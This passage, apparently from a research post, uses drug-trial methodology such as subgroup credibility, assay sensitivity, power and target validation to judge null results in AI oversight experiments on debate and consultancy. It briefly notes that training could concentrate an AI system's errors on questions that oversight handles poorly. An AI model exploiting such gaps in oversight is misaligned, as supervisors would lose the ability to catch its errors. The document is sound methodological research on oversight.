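| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
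| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

The AI judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained only 5.6 points, but it corrected a larger share of its errors than people did and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. Debate helped GPT-5.2 and probably Gemini 3 Flash, although only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant.

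Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently from people. Its plausible range is a loss of about 2 to 11 points, while the range for the 92 people is a gain of about 7 to 26. GPT-5.2's range, a gain of about 2 to 9, overlaps with the human range. The paper tests each kind of judge separately, but finding a significant gain in one group and a non-significant change in another does not show that the groups differ. The results support "debate helped these people but not Claude Sonnet 4" much better than "debate helps people but not AI models".

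The researchers also tried to give the AI judges more room to improve by instructing half of them to hold a true general belief and half a false one. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy then rose by only 1 point, but this average combined two large and opposite effects, much as in IPASS. Its accuracy rose from 86.4 to 99.5 per cent with a true belief and fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both conditions, and its overall gain of 9.9 points was close to the combined gain for people.

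However, a belief written into a prompt may not work like one a person holds. Carro and colleagues told models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. They acknowledge that some of the results may show how models handled those competing instructions.

Debate lowered the accuracy of three small open-source models, although the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 4B (from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent). Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true claim came first, and 42.4 per cent when it came second. A judge that favours the first argument this strongly is unreliable, so its null results are weak evidence about debate.

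The judge can also be a group. The researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, and the majority was correct 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not significantly improve accuracy further. Voting did not significantly help the AI judges, perhaps because the panels consisted of copies of the same model, which tended to make the same mistakes.

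The study is also limited because the researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them, and because most of the questions required specialised facts more than long chains of reasoning. They kept 507 of about 690 people, excluding some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. A company that hired people to supervise its models would need similar screening to expect similar results.

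### Is the subgroup real?

A team with a null result can nearly always find a subgroup in which the intervention seemed to work. If it tests 20 independent subgroups where the intervention has no effect, it has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Medical researchers can assess such claims with ICEMAN, a checklist that Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020. Its version for randomised trials has five main questions. The table applies them to the claim that debate helps AI judges only when the debaters can read something the judge can't, using the results from Kenton and colleagues.

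| ICEMAN question | Answer for the debate claim |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Unclear. They planned to compare types of task, but theory suggested that debate should also help with reasoning |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | Partly. Khan and colleagues had seen no benefit without a hidden text, but only when judge and debaters were the same model |
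| Does a statistical test of the difference make chance unlikely? | No. They tested debate within each type of task, but did not test whether the gain differed between types |
| Did they test only a few possible differences, or correct for testing many? | Partly. Type of task was a main comparison, but they also varied the judge, the number of turns and the prompts |
| If the factor is a matter of degree, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Not applicable. The article is either hidden or not |

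On these answers, the claim has fairly low credibility, mainly because nobody tested the difference directly. Li and colleagues set a somewhat looser standard for subgroups in failed cancer trials. They look for a plausible mechanism, a consistent pattern and an effect large enough to matter, even if the statistical test falls short. The debate claim does better by that standard, since a judge who can't see the article has more to learn from people who quote it. But Li and colleagues also say that doctors should never change routine treatment because of an unconfirmed subgroup that researchers found afterwards.

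The tasks with hidden information also differ from those without it in subject and difficulty, so a good follow-up would use the same questions in both conditions. Kenton and colleagues did this with one set of very hard science questions, letting debaters read an expert's explanation of the answer in one version but not in the other. Repeating this with other question sets, and testing whether the gain from debate differed between versions, would answer ICEMAN's third question.

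The word "only" is probably wrong in any case, because the people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues improved even though the debaters had no hidden text. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate can help without a hidden text if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Access to a hidden text may be just one way to give debaters that advantage.

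### What it costs to choose the questions

An experiment on the questions where debate works best can show that the mechanism is real, but it will overstate how much debate helps in practice. If debate adds 20 points on a quarter of questions and nothing on the rest, an experiment enriched to include only that quarter will measure a 20-point gain, but a supervisor who has to judge every question will gain an average of 5 points.

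Whether this matters depends on whether the supervisor can recognise the right questions. A developer can see whether a task involves a long document that the judge has no time to read, and could reserve debate for such tasks, just as doctors reserve gefitinib for tumours with the mutation. But it can't reserve debate for questions that the AI answers wrongly, because finding those is the purpose of oversight.

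An imperfect marker of which questions debate helps with may still be useful if debate lowers accuracy on the others. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 20 points on 25 of every 100 questions and lowers it by 5 points on the other 75. Using debate on every question raises average accuracy by 1.25 points. Using it only on questions selected by a marker that picks out 20 of the 25 helpful ones, along with 15 of the others, raises average accuracy by 3.25 points. A judge's uncertainty before the debate is one possible marker. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than confident people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

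Selecting verdicts by confidence after the debate has a more obvious drawback, which is that it leaves most answers unchecked. People were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, and 75.0 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6 per cent of verdicts were that confident. Out of 1,000 answers, a supervisor who relied on those verdicts would have 207 correct judgements, 69 wrong ones and 724 answers still to check in some other way.

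The unchecked answers are a greater danger in AI than in medicine. The way a trial selects patients does not change whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation. But if training penalises an AI system's errors only on the questions that debate handles well, its remaining errors will tend to be on the other questions.

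## Checking whether the trial could have shown an effect

A trial can give the right drug to the right patients at the right dose and still find no effect because it had too few patients, measured the wrong outcome, or enrolled people who would have recovered anyway. Regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from ICH E10, an international guideline that FDA published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001).

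Finding a difference between two treatments shows that the trial could detect one, but a null result leaves this open. According to the FDA guideline, if a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the study could not have distinguished an effective drug from a placebo.

A trial can lose assay sensitivity because it is poorly run. Patients may skip their tablets, take another medicine that interferes, or turn out not to have the disease. Judges in an oversight experiment may skip the arguments, ask a chatbot for the answer, or face questions whose answer key is wrong. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues told participants not to use tools such as ChatGPT and had them record their screens. Most such faults make the groups in a trial look more alike, so they are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

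### Adding a drug that already works

The most direct check is a trial with three groups, in which patients receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. Comparing the established drug with the placebo tests whether the trial could detect the effect of a drug that works.

| Established drug beats placebo? | New drug beats placebo? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both drugs probably work |
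| Yes | No | The trial could detect a working drug, so the result counts against the new one |
| No | No | The trial missed a drug that works, so it provides little evidence about the new one |
| No | Yes | The new drug probably works, and the established one may have missed by chance |

For the second row, the established drug should have an effect about as large as the one the developer hopes for from the new drug, because a trial that detects a large benefit could still miss a small one. The situation in the third row can arise without anyone making a mistake. Developers often design a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a working drug, so such a trial will miss a working drug one time in five.

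Antidepressant trials show why the extra group is worth including. Lexchin, Graham and colleagues asked three regulators how they interpret unsuccessful trials (*Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, 2020). The FDA replied that about half of all trials of effective antidepressants don't show that the drug works. A null result against placebo alone is therefore weak evidence that a new antidepressant doesn't work.

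The same survey found that regulators disagree on what a "failed trial" is. Health Canada uses the term for any trial that misses statistical significance on its main outcome, whatever the reason. The FDA called the term ambiguous because it can mean either that the trial missed an effect that was probably there or that it showed there was no effect. The European Medicines Agency does not officially use the term and would not apply it to a well-designed trial of a drug that does not work, since that trial produces useful information.

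Researchers usually call a trial "failed" if it lacked assay sensitivity, meaning it could not have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one. They call it "negative" if it had assay sensitivity but found no effect. Lexchin and colleagues note that a regulator can disregard a failed trial, whereas a negative one may keep the drug off the market. A company with a disappointing result therefore has reason to call the trial failed, but this is harder to claim if an established drug worked in the same trial.

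### Aprepitant

Aprepitant blocks the NK1 receptor, through which the signalling molecule substance P acts in the brain. Doctors now use it to prevent vomiting during chemotherapy, but its developers also hoped it would treat depression. In an early six-week trial, aprepitant and the established antidepressant paroxetine worked about equally well, and both beat placebo. In the dose-finding study that followed, neither aprepitant nor the established antidepressant fluoxetine beat placebo. That study was a failed trial in the strict sense, and the developers reasonably carried on.

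Keller, Montgomery and colleagues then ran five phase III trials with about 150 patients in each group, reported in *Lack of Efficacy of the Substance P (Neurokinin1 Receptor) Antagonist Aprepitant* (2006). Patients started with scores of 27 to 29 on a depression scale where lower is better. *Aprepitant gegen Depression unwirksam* (Oberpichler-Schwenk, 2005) gives the difference between each group's score and the placebo group's after eight weeks. A negative number means patients on the drug did better.

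| Trial | Aprepitant 160 mg | Aprepitant 80 mg | Paroxetine 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 059 | 0.2 | – | −2.2 |
| 061 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| 062 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| 063 | −0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| 073 | −0.7 | – | – |

Paroxetine was significantly better than placebo in all three trials that included it, but aprepitant was not in any trial at either dose. These three trials detected a gain of two or three points from paroxetine over placebo, even though patients on placebo improved by 12 to 15 points, so they could probably have detected a benefit of similar size from aprepitant. Trials 063 and 073 had no paroxetine group and would be much weaker evidence on their own.

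The developers had also checked target engagement with brain scans of healthy volunteers, which indicated that the trial doses kept most NK1 receptors blocked throughout the eight weeks. *The Significance of NK1 Receptor Ligands and Their Application* reports that more than 90 per cent of the receptors in one brain region were blocked in people who took over 100 mg a day for two weeks. Keller and colleagues concluded that aprepitant was not an effective treatment for depression, and that the trials did not support blocking NK1 receptors as a treatment.

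Rupniak and Kramer (2017), in *NK1 receptor antagonists for depression*, dispute the second conclusion. They argue that the doses may have been too low, and that drugs of this type had worked in five randomised trials. Kramer led one of those trials, which tested a related drug, and Kramer, Winokur and colleagues reported it as a success in *Demonstration of the efficacy and safety of a novel substance P (NK1)*. *Experimental medication treatment approaches for depression* describes an argument that these drugs need to block close to 100 per cent of the receptors to relieve depression.

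That is possible, and the paroxetine groups can't rule it out, because they test the trial, not the dose of aprepitant. But nobody can plausibly say that the trials couldn't detect an antidepressant or that aprepitant never reached the brain. The remaining question is whether blocking a few more receptors would matter, and few null results in oversight research narrow the dispute this much.

### Too few judgements

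Oversight experiments most often lose assay sensitivity by being too small. Suppose judges are right 75 per cent of the time without a protocol, and a team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the standard formula is:

*judgements per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The team needs 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090, judgements in each group.

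The formula assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. In practice each judge answers many questions, and a good judge tends to do well on all of them, so the tenth answer from one person adds less information than the first answer from someone new. If each judge works in only one group, the team should multiply the total by:

*1 + (judgements per judge − 1) × r*

where r is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. The data from Recchia and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Ten people in their second study answered 48 questions with web search but no AI help, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone would have produced about 6. The extra spread implies that r is about 0.05, although ten people can't pin it down.

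| Judgements per judge | Judges per group | Total judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 310 | 1,250 |
| 12 | 140 | 1,700 |
| 48 | 76 | 3,650 |

If each judge answers more questions, a team can recruit fewer judges, but the total work increases. The team can avoid most of the extra work by having each judge answer some questions with the protocol and others without it, so that differences between judges cancel out. However, practice with the protocol may carry over, since a judge who has seen a debater count false alarms may start counting them unaided.

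Results also vary with the questions asked. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the probability people assigned to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between participants. Hiring more judges to answer the same 48 questions would give a more precise result for those questions but little more information about whether it holds for others.

### Two nulls of different strength

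The two studies by Recchia and colleagues support very different conclusions, even though neither found an overall advantage over open consultancy.

In the first study, each of the 192 participants answered only four questions. They gave a probability for each answer, talked with GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimate. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments for both sides, which added something like a one-round debate to open consultancy.

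Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with the arguments and 69 per cent without them. The researchers had chosen the sample size mainly for a different test, which compared the model alone with people who had its help. With 384 judgements in each group, the plausible range for the effect of the arguments runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. A gain of 5 points is well within that range, so this null result is weak evidence that the arguments don't help.

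All 106 participants in the second study saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received the list of research questions. The researchers designed the study to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points, or four extra questions out of 48. It was far more precise than planned, because scores in the two groups had standard deviations of only 4 and 6 points. The plausible effect of the list ranges from about 3 points worse to 1 point better, so the study practically rules out a 5-point gain on those 48 questions.

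The second study also ran in two waves. In the first wave of 67 people, participants with the list did significantly worse than those without it, scoring 72 per cent against 74. In the second wave of 39, they scored 75 per cent against 74. By then the researchers had added a bonus of $15 for each right answer and told people they could spend longer than 20 minutes. Better incentives may have removed a real harm, but the second wave was small and the analysis by wave was exploratory, so chance is an equally good explanation.

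The small spread in scores is no larger than chance alone would produce, which suggests that participants hardly differed in how well they judged the answers. Most of them probably accepted the model's answers, since the model was right on 75 per cent of the questions and both groups scored almost exactly that.

### Measuring the wrong thing

The choice of outcome can decide which treatment does better in a trial. The FDA guideline gives the example of two painkillers for dental pain. A trial that gives most weight to pain in the first hour favours the drug that acts faster, while one that gives most weight to later hours favours the drug that lasts longer.

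Overall accuracy is a similar choice in oversight experiments, and it can hide the most important difference. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and two judges decide which to approve.

| | Right answers approved (of 75) | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75 | 0 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Judge B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 0.69 |

Judge A, which approves everything and so provides no oversight, has the same accuracy as Judge B, which catches more than half of the errors but rejects 15 good answers.

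The last column shows macro-F1, the measure that Elasky and colleagues used in May 2026. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The wrong-answer score combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of the judge's rejections that are correct. For Judge B these shares are 60 and 50 per cent, which gives a score of 0.55. A judge who approves everything gets a wrong-answer score of zero, however accurate the system is.

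Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because they were studying judges as a source of rewards. In their experiments, a proposer wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle, then argued that its answer was right. A critic, running on the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then labelled the answer right or wrong, as it might to decide the proposer's reward during training. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic, and checked the labels against hidden tests and answer keys.

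The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic, in points on a 100-point scale. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the answer itself, with consultancy listed first and debate second. It comes from the team's review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain (plausible range) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
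| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, debate cut the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. On the code problems, a second independent consultant did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

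The two null results came from well-powered experiments. The team calculates that, with almost 1,000 programming problems, it could reliably have detected gains as small as 3.3 points in one and 4.6 in the other. The puzzle experiments had only 120 puzzles, and their wide ranges suggest they could reliably detect only gains of about 12 to 14 points. If the true benefit for the Gemini pairing had been 5 points, the team would probably have reported a third null.

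Macro-F1 is a better outcome than accuracy for this purpose, but it is still a proxy for how a trained system would behave. The team did not train any model on the labels, so nobody knows whether a 14-point gain would produce a better-behaved system. Macro-F1 also weights the scores for right and wrong answers equally. A developer who thinks rewarding a wrong answer does more damage than withholding reward from a right one should, before seeing the results, choose a measure that reflects this.

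In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the result depended on which of three measures was used. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but they helped on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001). They also worsened the Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better).

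The arguments probably caused all three results by making people less willing to adopt the model's answer. That helped when the model was wrong. When the model was right, as it was three times out of four, people became less confident but did not switch to the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues did not find the trade-off that Kenton and colleagues had seen with AI judges.

In the second study, by contrast, the list of research questions did not help people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. When GPT-4 was right, people with the list moved less towards its answer than people without the list (p = 0.028). So the overall null result in that study doesn't hide a useful gain in catching errors. Splitting the results by whether GPT-4 was right was exploratory in both studies, and the first study's result deserves a new experiment designed to test it.

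Even accuracy on the model's errors can overstate how well people catch them. In the first study, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. Others were slips or lucky guesses. The participant had caught the model contradicting itself, or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways, in only 40. On that stricter count, people caught about a fifth of the model's errors.

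### No room to improve

The FDA guideline also warns about patients who tend to get better on their own, because a drug can't add much to a recovery that is already happening. An oversight experiment has the same problem when the comparison group already does nearly as well as the protocol could.

Open consultancy with an accurate adviser is a hard comparison to beat. If the model is right on 75 per cent of questions, a judge who always follows it scores 75 per cent, and a protocol can improve on that only where the model is wrong. A 5-point gain overall requires a 20-point gain on that quarter of the questions, with no losses on the rest. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had talked to the model scored 71 per cent, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answers.

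Experiments need more judgements to detect a protocol's benefit as models improve. Suppose a protocol lets judges catch half of the model's errors without rejecting any right answers. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, the protocol raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and an experiment needs about 150 judgements per group to detect that. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the same protocol raises accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the experiment needs about 900 judgements per group.

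Researchers could get more errors by using ordinary consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time. But a judge who knows this has no reason to defer to the adviser, and Recchia and colleagues wanted to study deference. They argue that real supervisors will usually know, or be able to guess, what a generally reliable model has claimed. It seems better to keep the realistic error rate and collect enough judgements on the model's errors to analyse them separately, even though this is expensive.

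The second study by Recchia and colleagues left room for participants' scores to improve. Two of the ten people who worked without AI help scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answers, so non-experts with a search engine could answer most of these questions. The ten averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else, so there is no sign that seeing the model's answers helped. However, this group was very small, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

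The highest score a protocol can reach is often well below 100 per cent. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairings where debate helped, judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's score at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also reran the judging of the larger Qwen debates with a stronger judge, and with a simpler prompt.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
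|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate scored about 84 every time. Its gain over the comparison shrank from 14 points to 2 because the comparison's score rose. A small experiment with the stronger judge would have produced a null result, even though the debates were the same.

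The table also includes an unfair comparison. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to check the answer independently. When there was only one speaker, this apparently led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers, so about half of the 14-point gain came from the comparison group's bad instructions. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure. The equivalent mistake in a drug trial is to compare a new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

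Lack of room for improvement may also explain why debate had no effect in two pairings. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the judge had little to gain by listening. But the judges also checked far less once a critic was present, and they tended to summarise its statement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues describe the null results as failures to use the critic's signal. That may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the cause was how the judges used the critic or the critic's lack of advantage over them.

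### What could stand in for the established drug?

Testing the judge with a better critic would distinguish between those two explanations. The experimenters could have someone who knows the answer write a short critique that identifies the decisive flaw, then substitute it for the weak critic's statement. If the gpt-oss judge now rejects the wrong answers, it can use good criticism and the original critic was too weak. If it still approves them, the judge is the problem, and improving the debaters is unlikely to help.

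An expert critique like this could serve the same purpose as paroxetine in the aprepitant trials. Oversight research has no protocol that reliably works for every judge and task, so researchers can't use an established treatment for comparison, as they can in psychiatry. Several substitutes are available, and they test different things.

| Substitute | What success would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
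| Give the judge the decisive evidence, such as the passage that settles the question | The judge can understand the evidence and the outcome measure can register it | The effect may be far larger than any protocol would produce |
| Put an expert's critique in the place of the critic's statement | The judge can also use criticism in the format of a debate | Someone has to write the critiques, and critics may never match them |
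| Run the same debaters and judges on questions with a hidden text, where debate has usually helped | The debaters and judges are capable of a successful debate | Success on those questions doesn't show that the other questions could register a benefit |
| Give the judge a more accurate adviser | Judges respond to advice | Accuracy can rise through deference alone |

The last substitute is the worst, because the experiment would pass its check even if judges never evaluated anything. The expert critique is probably the best for debate, because it keeps the format and changes only the quality of the help. For the rare disease question, the critique would be one sentence giving the number of false alarms for every true case.

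An early one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues included a check of this kind without calling it that. Quotations raised accuracy even though workers already had the story, so the experiment could detect at least one kind of help. This makes the lack of any gain from the arguments more informative. Neither study by Recchia and colleagues had a group that received help known to be good. The second study is precise enough to rule out a 5-point gain from the list of questions, but it can't show whether any form of help would have overcome participants' trust in the model.

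A check that gives judges decisive evidence can be too easy to pass. If the evidence raises accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, an experiment with 30 judgements per group will usually detect the improvement, but detecting a protocol that raises accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent takes nearly 1,500 per group. A team could therefore pass the check and still have little chance of detecting the protocol's effect.

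The team can dilute the expert critique to make its effect smaller. If the critique adds 30 points, including it on one question in six, chosen at random, and putting a harmless critique of the same length on the others gives an expected gain of 5 points. If the experiment detects that gain but finds none from the debates, the null result is evidence against those debates, much as paroxetine's detectable effect made the aprepitant trials evidence against aprepitant. Judges who see mostly useless critiques may stop reading them, which could make the actual gain smaller, so the team should first measure it in a pilot.

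## Deciding that the target was wrong

A drug based on a sound idea should work if it reaches its target at a high enough dose, in suitable patients and in a sensitive trial. Failure under these conditions still doesn't prove that the target was wrong, because the molecule may have had a separate harmful effect that cancelled the benefit. Developers can be much more confident that the target was wrong if several different drugs engage it and fail, or if separate evidence shows that it doesn't drive the disease.

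New ideas about targets are probably right less often than phase II success rates suggest. *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target* (Bunnage, 2011) reported that 25 per cent of the drugs entering phase II went on to phase III, but many of those drugs probably acted on targets that older drugs had already proved useful.

Suppose a drug with a sound target has a 30 per cent chance of failing because of some defect of its own. One failure would not be surprising, but three unrelated drugs would all fail for such reasons less than 3 per cent of the time (0.3^3). This assumes the defects are independent. If all three trials ended too soon, for example, the second and third failures would add little evidence that the target was wrong.

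Verubecestat was one of several BACE-1 inhibitors that lowered amyloid-beta without helping patients. Together, these failures are much stronger evidence against BACE-1 as a target than the failure of one drug would be. That evidence doesn't extend to amyloid itself, since antibodies that clear existing amyloid have modestly slowed patients' decline.

### Four drugs that block CETP

Blood carries cholesterol in particles called lipoproteins. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to other lipoproteins, so blocking it raises HDL cholesterol and can also lower LDL cholesterol. Drug developers hoped that raising HDL cholesterol would prevent heart attacks.

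*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* describes the phase III trial of the first such drug, torcetrapib. The 15,067 patients took a statin with or without torcetrapib. More of those on torcetrapib died or had cardiovascular events, and the trial ended early, after a median of 550 days.

Nobody knew the reason at the time. According to *Obicetrapib*, a review of a later drug, researchers eventually found that torcetrapib's structure raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, among other effects unrelated to CETP. Later CETP inhibitors lack those structural features. The trial justified abandoning torcetrapib, but it was a poor test of CETP as a drug target because torcetrapib's toxicity could have hidden a benefit.

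Dalcetrapib avoided the toxicity but was a weaker inhibitor. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that it raised HDL cholesterol by 31 to 40 per cent, left LDL cholesterol unchanged and did not reduce cardiovascular events. This result counted against the idea that raising HDL cholesterol by that much is enough to reduce cardiovascular events, but it couldn't show what a stronger inhibitor would do.

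Evacetrapib was stronger, but about 13 per cent of patients had a cardiovascular event whether they took it or a placebo. The researchers stopped that trial for futility after a median follow-up of 791 days. By then three CETP inhibitors had failed, and a company that judged the target by the number of failures might well have given up on it.

The fourth drug, anacetrapib, did reduce major coronary events. In a trial of about 30,000 people, 10.8 per cent of those on anacetrapib had one, compared with 11.8 per cent on placebo. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* gives the median follow-up as 1,497 days and notes that the evacetrapib trial had stopped before the point in follow-up when anacetrapib's benefit appeared. Merck expected too little support from regulators, so it never applied to sell anacetrapib.

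| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | What the result ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Up 72% | Down by up to 20% in early studies | Using torcetrapib |
| Dalcetrapib | Up 31–40% | No change | A large benefit from a modest rise in HDL alone |
| Evacetrapib | More than doubled | Down by about a third | A large benefit within about two years |
| Anacetrapib | Up 138% in an earlier trial | Down 40% in the same trial | The claim that blocking CETP can't help |

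The first three drugs failed, probably for three different reasons: toxicity, weak inhibition and too short a trial. Several failures justify rejecting a target only if each trial was a fair test of it.

### The right molecule for the wrong reason

Genetic studies helped explain the pattern. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises HDL is a little like running a lifelong trial. This method is called Mendelian randomisation.

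*CANHEART* summarises one such analysis. Based on the usual link between HDL cholesterol and heart disease, carriers of a variant that raises HDL should have had 13 per cent lower odds of a heart attack. Their odds were only 1 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 12 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. Variants that raised LDL cholesterol did clearly increase the risk. HDL therefore looks more like a marker of low risk than a cause of it.

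Genetic variants that disable CETP seem to protect people. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* describes a pooled analysis of nearly 60,000 people, in which carriers had 30 per cent lower odds of coronary heart disease. They had higher HDL and lower LDL, and the reduction in risk was about what their lower LDL would predict. So developers probably chose a useful molecule to block but were wrong about why blocking it would help.

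Obicetrapib, the newest CETP inhibitor, tests the revised explanation. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), announced in September that the European Commission had given the drug its first approval anywhere. The UK regulator, the MHRA, approved it in November. As evidence of benefit, the MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) cites two year-long trials in which LDL cholesterol fell by 36 and 33 per cent compared with placebo. It cites no evidence that the drug reduces heart attacks.

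That evidence should come from PREVAIL, a trial in about 10,000 patients with cardiovascular disease. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports that an independent board will review interim data in the first quarter of 2027, and that the trial will run to the end of that year unless it stops early. In an earlier one-year trial, patients on obicetrapib had 21 per cent fewer events. That is encouraging, but that trial was part of the company's programme to show that the drug lowers cholesterol, and anacetrapib's benefit took much longer to appear.

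### Genetic evidence before a trial

Developers can also use genetics to choose a target before they spend money on a trial. In 2015 Matthew Nelson and colleagues estimated that genetic support doubles a drug's chance of getting from clinical trials to approval. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) revisited the question with newer data and found that the chance more than doubled when it was clear which gene caused the disease.

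Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with databases of genetic findings. They defined relative success as:

*relative success = chance of success with genetic support ÷ chance of success without it*

From phase I to launch, the ratio was 2.6 overall and 3.7 for targets supported by evidence from inherited diseases with a known causal gene. The advantage was largest in phases II and III, where efficacy matters most, as one would expect if genetics helps to identify the right target.

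Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 10 per cent of drugs without genetic support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies that 26 per cent of those with it do. The 2.6 estimate may not show how much a company would gain by choosing targets with genetic support, because researchers discovered most of that support after the drug programmes had begun. The analysis also didn't account for whether a disease comes from too much or too little of a gene's activity, so a drug that changed the activity in the wrong direction could still count as supported.

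A gene can also be a clear cause of a disease without leading to a drug. Bunnage gave the example of Nav1.7, a channel in nerve cells. People born without a working version feel almost no pain, so companies were keen to block it. In *Converting human genetic insights into new medicines*, Pfizer's Rolph later listed the gene among those whose effects scientists did not understand well enough to design a drug.

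Pelacarsen failed despite strong genetic support and clear target engagement. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level is mainly inherited. Genetics had long supported the particle as a cause of heart disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The trial enrolled more than 8,300 people who already had cardiovascular disease. According to HealthDay's *AHA* (2026), the median level after a year was 64 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233 on placebo, yet 12.3 per cent of patients on the drug had a major cardiovascular event, against 12.1 per cent on placebo. Those figures practically rule out a reduction in risk of more than about 10 per cent.

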